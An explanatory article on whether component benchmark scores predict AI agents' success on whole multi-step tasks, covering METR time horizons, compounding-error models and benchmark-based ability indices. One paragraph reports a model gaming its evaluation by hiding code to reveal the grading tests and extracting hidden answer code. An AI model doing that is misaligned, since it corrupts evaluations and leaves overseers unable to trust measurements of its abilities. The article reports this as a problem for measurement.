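# Can Benchmark Scores for Separate Skills Predict Whether an AI Agent Finishes a Whole Task?

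## What skill scores and whole-task success measure

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it carry out tasks. The model produces only text, which the scaffold turns into actions such as running commands, reading files, and calling other programs. The scaffold also gives the model tools and a memory, and prompts it again after every step so that it can choose its next action based on the results. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another.

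A component benchmark tests one skill in isolation, such as choosing the right function call or fixing one piece of code. An end-to-end test gives the agent a whole job of many steps and checks the final result. The agent's end-to-end success is the share of jobs it gets right. People who give agents real work care about end-to-end success, but much of the published evidence consists of component scores. Researchers disagree about how well those scores predict whether an agent will finish the job.

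### One job and its steps

Take a company whose nightly job reads a supplier's sales files and loads them into a database. One morning the sales report comes up empty. To repair the pipeline, an agent has to:

1. read the job's log and find the point where it stopped;
2. find the script that was running at that point;
3. compare last night's files with older ones and work out that the supplier has renamed a field and changed the date format;
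4. rewrite the conversion script for the new format;
5. rerun the job on the missed files, with the right command and the right arguments;
6. check that the database now holds every sale once and that the totals match.

Tests exist for most of the individual steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds that represent short stretches of a developer's work. A multiple-choice question in their suite, about which of four files is a shell script, is a small version of step 2, and a similar question could cover the log in step 1. Their suite also has a 56-minute task very close to steps 3 and 4, in which the model writes a Python script that converts JSON data (a common text format for records) from one layout to another, inferring the rules from example files. HumanEval, a set of programming problems,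 and SWE-bench, in which the model has to resolve an issue reported in an open-source project, test the coding alone. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ToolBench test the tool use in step 5. None of these tests covers step 6, because the benchmark's own grader does the checking. In a component test for step 6, the model would be shown a finished table and asked whether it is right.

Whether something counts as a component or a whole task depends on the job being done. The 56-minute conversion task is a complete task in Kwa and colleagues' suite but only part of the pipeline repair.

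A component benchmark does not test the link between steps, because it gives the model a clean starting point each time. In the pipeline, step 4 starts from whatever the agent concluded in step 3, so an agent that misread the date format may write flawless code for the wrong format. A task in which later steps depend on earlier ones is a chain. A long task is not necessarily a chain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of results from Kwa's organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California), gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. These are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up.

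Counting steps is a poor guide too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows one run of 98 agent actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them mattered, because the rest changed nothing outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The paper also distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, because repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations.

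A single success on a whole task doesn't show that the agent would succeed again. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds in six. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts, and in 15 of them both are successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. For pass@2 it is 27/28, or 96%. Pass@k is the relevant measure if someone will be there to discard failed attempts, and pass^k is the relevant one if not.

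The measure is still in use. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, applies it to τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, such as returns and address changes. The agent has 15 tools for these tasks, 7 of which alter the shop's records. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original 2024 result, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. If the agent had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks, while it completed others nearly every time.

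### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that component scores predict end-to-end success can mean different things, and evidence for it in one sense may be worthless in another.

A prediction of whole-task success can be about the level, which is the share of whole tasks an agent will finish. It can also be about the ranking, which is whether the model with better component scores will also finish more whole tasks. Or it can be about the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

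Component scores can rank two models correctly without predicting how often either one finishes the whole task. Suppose model A averages 96% on component tests of the six pipeline steps and model B averages 90%. Given the same 100 broken pipelines, A repairs 45 and B repairs 20. A company that used the component scores to choose between them would have picked the better model. But a company that read 96% as a forecast of A's success rate, and so let A work without a person checking, would have been left with 55 broken pipelines instead of the four it expected. The ranking would also have been correct if A had repaired 94 and B 88, or if A had repaired three and B two.

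Conversely, a forecast can be close on both levels and still rank the models wrongly. If a forecaster predicts 46% for one model and 44% for another, and the results are 44% and 46% respectively, each prediction is off by two points, but the order is reversed.

Studies often use the correlation between two benchmarks across models as evidence. A high rank correlation shows that the benchmarks put the models in a similar order. Predicting a model's success rate on whole tasks from its skill score requires running several models on both kinds of test and fitting a line from one score to the other. That line holds only for whole tasks like the ones used to fit it.

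### How METR computes a time horizon

A success rate depends on which tasks the test includes. Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that could cover both very weak and very strong models, so they used human working time as the unit.

Researchers start by timing skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If a task has no usable human time, researchers estimate one.

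Next, the agent attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the passing threshold at human performance. For the eight-hour research-engineering tasks, that threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. In a form equivalent to the one Kwa and colleagues print, the predicted probability of success on a task of length *t* is

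*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fitting procedure finds two numbers for each agent. The first, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the 50% time horizon. The second, *β*, is how steeply the curve falls. METR showed in a March 2026 analysis of its own method that the horizon for any success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). For an 80% success rate, the term in the first parentheses is one quarter.

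Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours. If *β* is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, 30 minutes. If *β* is 0.5, the quarter gets squared and the 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes. The two curves give these success rates:

| Length of task in human working time | Steeper curve (*β* = 1) | Shallower curve (*β* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
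| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

So someone can predict an agent's 50% horizon exactly and still misjudge its success rate on half-hour tasks by a wide margin. In the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which implies a *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1.

The logistic curve is one possible choice, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores another, in which the chance of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human.

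A two-hour horizon means that the agent can do tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project two hours, not, as people often assume, that it runs unattended for that long. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore be doing work that an experienced insider would finish in less than half an hour.

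An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite then in use. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would therefore learn little from the horizon about whether GPT-5 could do one particular two-hour job.

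### How uncertain the horizon itself is

Time horizon estimates are imprecise, which limits how well component scores can predict them. The estimates are least precise for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks that those models fail.

METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. No task was longer than 30 hours. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told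 Lee that adding or removing one task could shift this estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find programmers free to do it. METR has since begun to extend its range of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

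Fitting the curve also introduces error. Strong agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, where a steep curve would predict near-certain success, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower. With so few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also lowered the model's 50% horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

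The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

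Kwa and colleagues had already given a simple explanation for that contrast. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. This affects comparisons between models much less than it affects the value for any one model. But equal ratios between horizons need not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

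All of this assumes that METR can tell a pass from a fail. In June 2026 that assumption failed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) but left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

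METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. The same set of runs could have given some support to both a forecast of 12 hours based on component scores and a rival forecast of 250 hours. To judge the model's capability, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

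## The view that step success rates multiply

An agent has to get through all six steps to repair the sales pipeline, so the simplest forecast for the whole job is the product of its success rates on the steps. Model A, which averaged 96% on component tests, would get 0.96 to the sixth power, or 78%. Model B, at 90%, would get 53%. In the example, A repaired 45 of the 100 pipelines and B repaired 20, so both forecasts are too high, but 78% is much closer to A's actual 45% than 96% is. The forecast for A barely changes if the six rates are unequal, because six rates that average 96% always have a product between 76% and 78%.

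When every step is necessary, an agent's chance of finishing a chain of steps is exactly its chance of passing the first, times its chance of passing the second given that it passed the first, times its chance of passing the third given that it passed the first two, and so on. The product rule replaces each of these conditional chances with the score from a component test, and critics of the rule mostly object to that replacement.

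### From step success to chain length

If an agent passes each step with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must succeed, its chance of finishing the chain is

*P* = *p*^*n*

To find the longest chain that it finishes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. That gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest chain at 50% | Longest chain at 80% |
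|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will fail most 100-step chains. Raising its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it finish chains about ten times as long.

When the per-step success rate *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate. The longest chain an agent has a 50% chance of finishing is then about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the chain. Improving from 98% to 99% per step lengthens it from 34 steps to about 69, while improving from 50% to 51% still leaves it under two steps.

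In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. If the longest chain that models finish half the time starts at one step and doubles every few months, the success rate per step rises with each doubling from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone who looked only at the step scores would think progress was slowing, even though the tasks that models could finish kept doubling in length. Sinha and colleagues offered the calculation as an illustration, and in their own experiments step accuracy fell as the chain went on.

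The same arithmetic makes forecasts sensitive to small errors in the step scores. Suppose an agent gets 495 of 500 questions right on a component benchmark. Its measured error rate is 1%, but because that estimate rests on only five errors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For a 100-step chain, the product rule then gives a success rate between about 10% and 70%. A few wrongly marked questions could shift the forecast by a similar amount. So even if the rule were exactly right, forecasting a long chain would require far more precise step scores than most component benchmarks can supply.

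### LeCun's argument about generated text

The best-known use of the product rule is Yann LeCun's argument about text generated by language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that errors must therefore compound. He made this argument in March 2023 at the NYU debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* and has repeated it in lectures since.

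In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. He let *e* be the chance that any given token leads out of the smaller tree, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. This is the product rule with 1 − *e* in place of *p*. The chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens if *e* is 1%, and after about 700 if *e* is 0.1%. On his slide, LeCun called models that generate answers this way "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

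Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert, had analysed this worry by 2010, before today's language models. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies their analysis to text. If a program's average error rate is *ε* over *T* steps, its total error is at least *ε* × *T*. In the worst case, each mistake takes the program further from anything the expert demonstrated, which makes the next mistake more likely, and total error grows with the square of *T*.

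In a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 he had added the assumption to his slide, in a New York University seminar titled *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025). His conclusion stayed the same. In the interview he allowed that developers can train a model to give good answers to perhaps 80% of the questions people usually ask. But he said the prompts they can train on are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and he expects models to produce nonsense on the rest.

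Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the standard reply that the algebra is right but describes a model whose errors are equally likely at every position, occur independently, and can never be undone. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* had pointed out early on that errors can be undone. A model that reasons in writing can give a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance that it ends up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

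Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with one that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track slips with probability *e*, and a model that is off track recovers with probability *r*. Over a long run, the model is on track for a fraction *r*/(*e* + *r*) of the steps. If *e* is 1% and *r* is 10%, that fraction is 91%, and it stays there however long the run continues. With the same *e*, LeCun's formula gives a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps and almost no chance after 1,000. Miranda describes how to test which formula fits real systems better but reports no results.

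Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an error. If an answer that contains a slip and its correction counts as correct, then the slip doesn't take the answer out of LeCun's smaller tree, and *e* covers only the slips that the model never corrects. The formula can still hold with this definition, but *e* would have to be about seven in a million for a model that gets half of its 100,000-token runs right. Nobody can measure this rate by checking tokens one at a time, because a checker would have to know which slips the model was going to correct.

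One LessWrong commenter defended LeCun on other grounds. They argued that if a model's choice of next token differs at all from that of the human writers it learned from, its text becomes less typical of human writing as it gets longer. The model must then continue from text unlike anything in its training, with no guarantee that it will do so sensibly. Another commenter replied that the text only has to make sense, not imitate human writing perfectly. The first commenter later said that "doomed" was much stronger than what they believed.

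In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer's correctness depends on its key tokens, the ones that rely on distant context, and that errors on other tokens become rare. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text are of this kind. On their account, the *n* in the formula should be the number of key tokens. In a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens, a 1% error rate on those alone gives a 40% chance of success, compared with 0.004% if success depended on all 1,000 tokens at the same error rate.

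But the 40% still comes from multiplication. If key tokens are always 9% of the text, success still falls exponentially with length, though eleven times more slowly. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark.

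For agents, this objection strengthens the product rule more than it weakens it. A defender of the rule can accept that most tokens and actions don't matter, as in the 98-action run described earlier, and multiply the success rates of only the few decisions that do.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the same reasoning to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, published in May 2025. He used a minute of human working time as his unit and compared the results with METR's success rates for tasks of different lengths, which Kwa and colleagues had just published.

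Ord borrowed his model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes, as with a radioactive atom, which is no likelier to decay in its thousandth minute than in its first. An agent with a constant hazard rate *λ* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability exp(−*λt*). This curve halves at regular intervals, so it can also take the form

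*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, ln(2)/*λ*. It is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon.

With one-minute steps, this is the product rule again. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 98.85% chance of completing each minute of work, so its chance of completing the full hour is 0.9885 to the 60th power, or about 50%. Ord points out that step size makes no difference. The model gives the same success rate for one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

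If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate. The model also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both days right.

On this model, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour could be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. From these ratios and the seven-month doubling time that METR reported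 at the time, Ord estimated that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If horizons double faster, those delays shrink in proportion.

Ord checked the model's fit by drawing an exponential curve for each of the six agents in METR's chart of success rates by task length, next to METR's logistic curve. He judged that the exponential fitted some agents better and others worse, and was about as good overall. He preferred it because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable number, while METR's has two. He did not compare the two curves statistically, but recommended that someone do so.

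The chart could not easily have settled the matter. Here are the two curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon, with METR's steepness *β* set to 1:

| Length of task in human working time | Constant hazard rate | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

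On tasks of up to an hour, the curves are never more than about four percentage points apart. They differ much only on tasks several times as long as the agent's horizon, and METR's suite has comparatively few long tasks. The choice of curve still matters to someone deciding whether to give the agent an eight-hour job, because one curve predicts a success rate of one in nine and the other predicts one in 250.

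A second check of Ord's model is the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard rate implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, all higher than the 3.1 that Ord's model implies.

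A high ratio means that success declines more slowly with length than a single exponential curve allows. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explains in a footnote that this can happen even if the mechanism is right, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks in a suite and three hours on the other half. Its hazard rate is constant within each task, but its 50% horizon over the whole suite is 50 minutes and its 80% horizon is 12.5 minutes, a ratio of four. It succeeds on 20% of four-hour tasks, while a single half-life of 50 minutes would predict less than 4%. Forecasts from a single half-life could therefore be badly wrong for long tasks even if the mechanism is right.

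Human success also declined more slowly than it would under the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the model's 12-hour success rate as 6.25%, but by his squaring rule it should be 0.4%, so the gap is much wider than he states. People may be better than agents at catching their mistakes, or the curve may be flatter because it mixes strong and weak performers, just as mixing easy and hard tasks flattens it.

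Ord claimed only that the hazard rate was roughly constant on METR's tasks, and he called the evidence "merely suggestive". A good fit was also only indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He left open whether the model would hold on tasks other than METR's, which were all scored automatically, involved no other agents, and set few limits on resources.

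He also did not treat the matching growth of METR's horizons as proof of a constant hazard rate. The 50% and 80% horizons had doubling times of 212 and 213 days. That implies newer models had lower hazard rates by the same factor at every task length, which could happen whether or not the hazard rate is constant within a task. He suggested using the constant rate as a baseline, so that departures from it might reveal what agents do wrong. One way to look for departures is to fit a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall with length.

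### Counting subtasks instead of minutes

If longer tasks are harder for agents, a likely reason is that they contain more subtasks to get right. The time a human needs doesn't itself make an agent fail, but it roughly tracks the number of subtasks. Suppose an agent can handle 98% of the kinds of subtask that come up in software work. It can then handle every subtask in 82% of tasks with ten subtasks, and in half of tasks with 34. Its hazard rate is the share of subtasks it can't handle, which here is 2%.

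In some tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to the number of subtasks. Renaming 500 files by hand takes a person all afternoon, but an agent that can rename one can probably rename them all. A five-minute job may depend on one fact that the agent doesn't know. A long task may also offer several routes to the same result, so the agent can avoid a subtask it can't do. But planning and coordinating the work may get harder as the number of subtasks grows.

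Subtasks have a clear advantage over human minutes for predicting whole-task success from component scores. A component benchmark can estimate the share of subtasks that an agent handles, provided that its questions resemble the subtasks in the real job, but it can't estimate a failure rate per human minute. The drawback is that people have to decide what counts as one subtask. Dividing the same job into smaller pieces produces more subtasks, each with a higher success rate, whereas others can check how long a job takes by timing it.

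If an agent fails because a task contains a subtask it can't do, it will fail that task every time, which would explain GPT-5's consistent failures on some tasks near its horizon. An exponential curve could then fit the average success rate over many tasks but be wrong about repeated attempts at any one of them. Running the agent again would help only if its failures were due to chance rather than a missing skill.

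### What has to be true of the steps

For the product rule to give the right forecast from component scores, five things generally have to hold. In the pipeline repair they would look like this:

- Someone knows all the steps and has a score for each. Since no benchmark covers step 6, its success rate would be a guess, and leaving it out would make the forecast too high.
- Every step is necessary. If the agent could ask the supplier to resend the files in the old format, it could finish without rewriting the script, and the forecast would be too low.
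- Each step is as hard in the chain as it was in the test. Without the test's clean starting point, and after thousands of lines of logs and files, the agent may do worse.
- Failures occur independently. If the agent fails several steps on the same few pipelines, perhaps because those have unusually messy files, more of the other pipelines come through intact than the rule predicts.
- The agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that misread the date format in step 3 might see in step 6 that the totals don't match, and go back. The rule counts that run as a failure.

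When these conditions don't hold, the forecast can be too high or too low, and the errors can cancel out. An agent that finds steps harder in a chain than on their own, but repairs some of its mistakes, could still have a success rate close to the product of its step scores. So the rough fit between Ord's curve and METR's data can't establish that failures are independent or that agents never recover.

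A defender of the rule can meet the last condition by choosing larger steps. If "convert the files correctly" is one step, and the test lets the agent run its script, look at the output and try again, the step's score already includes those repairs. Only mistakes that the agent discovers during a later step remain a problem.

The independence assumption matters more in longer chains. Suppose that all six pipeline steps are necessary, that the agent repairs nothing, and that each step succeeds 96% of the time in the chain, as it did in the test. Then the agent must finish between 76% and 96% of the jobs, whatever the pattern of its failures. Model A finished 45%, so clustered failures can't explain this, and some steps must have been harder in the chain than in the test. With 100 steps at 99% each, the agent could finish anywhere from 0% to 99% of the jobs. The product rule's prediction of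 37% therefore depends entirely on the assumption that failures are independent.

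## The view that one general ability links all the scores

Some researchers infer that all the scores depend on one general ability, because a model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on others. On this view, model A repairs more pipelines than model B for the same reason that it writes better code and answers more science questions correctly. A company could then forecast a new model's success at pipeline repair from any tests that measure general ability well, even if none of them involves a pipeline. It would not need what the product rule requires, which is a list of the steps in the job, a score for each step, and an assumption about how failures on different steps are related.

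This view allows for step success rates that multiply within each job, because an ability that raises an agent's success rate on every step also raises the product of those rates. But the forecaster learns how ability relates to whole-task success from past results, and so doesn't need to know how often failures coincide or how often agents repair their mistakes. If both rates change steadily as ability rises, the past results already reflect them.

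### How far benchmarks agree on which models are better

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 (given as 15 elsewhere on Epoch's page), and each pair had at least five models in common. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

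The small gap between those last two figures is good evidence for a general ability. If coding and maths were separate skills, scores on coding benchmarks should correlate much more strongly with each other than with scores on maths benchmarks.

But benchmark scores can also correlate because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose five models came out in 2023 and five in 2025, and every newer model beats every older one on two benchmarks. Suppose also that the two benchmarks' rankings are unrelated among models from the same year. The rank correlation across all ten models would still be 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch's median.

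Epoch AI itself warns that almost any test will rank models in a similar order if they were released years apart. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. In a newsletter post, Epoch named METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, as highly correlated benchmarks on which current models still differ. The correlations are therefore a poor guide for choosing between two models released in the same month.

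### How Epoch turns many scores into one number

To predict a success rate, a forecaster needs a scale that covers both models and tests, which a rank correlation doesn't provide. Epoch built one with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. Researchers can use it to compare students who took different exams, as long as enough students took more than one.

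Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to whole benchmarks. In their formula, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model whose ability is half a unit above the difficulty scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and 95% on one with a slope of 6. A steep slope means the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so a small increase in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

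Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

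The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI gives a model an index value only if it has at least four benchmark results. It refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it.

One number per model reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the real scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. The exact shape of the curve that converts a model's number into a score hardly matters, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores left out of the fit about as well.

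The company with the broken pipelines could use the same formula. Suppose model A has an index of 150 and repaired 45% of the pipelines, while model B has an index of 140 and repaired 20%. Their odds of success were 0.82 to 1 and 0.25 to 1, so ten index points multiply the odds by about 3.3. A new model with an index of 160 should have odds of 2.7 to 1, or a success rate of 73%. The company can make this forecast without knowing any of the steps. But it had to run two models on 100 real pipelines first, and two results are too few to show whether the formula fits.

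### From general ability to time horizons

METR's logistic curve is already a formula of this kind, with the human working time for a task in place of its difficulty. Suppose that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, so that *D* = *a* + *b* × ln(*t*). Putting this into Ho and colleagues' formula gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), with *β* = *αb* and ln(*h*) = (*C* − *a*)/*b*

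The first part is METR's curve. The last part means that the logarithm of the 50% horizon *h* rises linearly with ability, so equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by the same factor. Researchers who forecast horizons from an ability score therefore use the logarithm of the horizon.

Fithian gave each AI one ability score based on its results on METR's tasks, and found that a straight line from those scores to the logarithms of METR's horizons fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. This means METR's horizon is very nearly a general ability score for METR's tasks, converted into minutes. Both sets of numbers came from the same tasks, so the fit doesn't test whether other benchmarks can predict a horizon.

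*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same link in the other direction. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, calibrates those estimates to human completion times, and then predicts how long people would need for the tasks in a new benchmark. If the calibration holds for the new tasks, researchers could put the benchmark on METR's scale without paying anyone to work through it.

To see whether other benchmarks could predict horizons, Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published one. They fitted a line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of these models, and kept the other 40% to check it. They then tried the same with single benchmarks:

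| What predicts the horizon | R² | Models available |
|---|---|---|
| Ability estimated from many benchmarks | 0.85 | about 26 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 | about 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 | not stated |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 | at least 5 each |
| SWE-bench Verified | below 0 | not stated |

Ho and colleagues give only one R² for the combined ability score, 0.85, and don't state whether it describes the models used for fitting or the models held out for testing. A footnote calls the single-benchmark figures "test" values, so 0.85 is probably the result for the held-out models. There would have been only about ten of these. Six single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR.

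The most striking result for component scores is that of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A model answers them without using tools or carrying out any task, yet its score accounts for three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than giving every model the average would have, even though its tasks look far more like METR's and someone choosing a benchmark by reasoning through the skills a task needs would have picked it.

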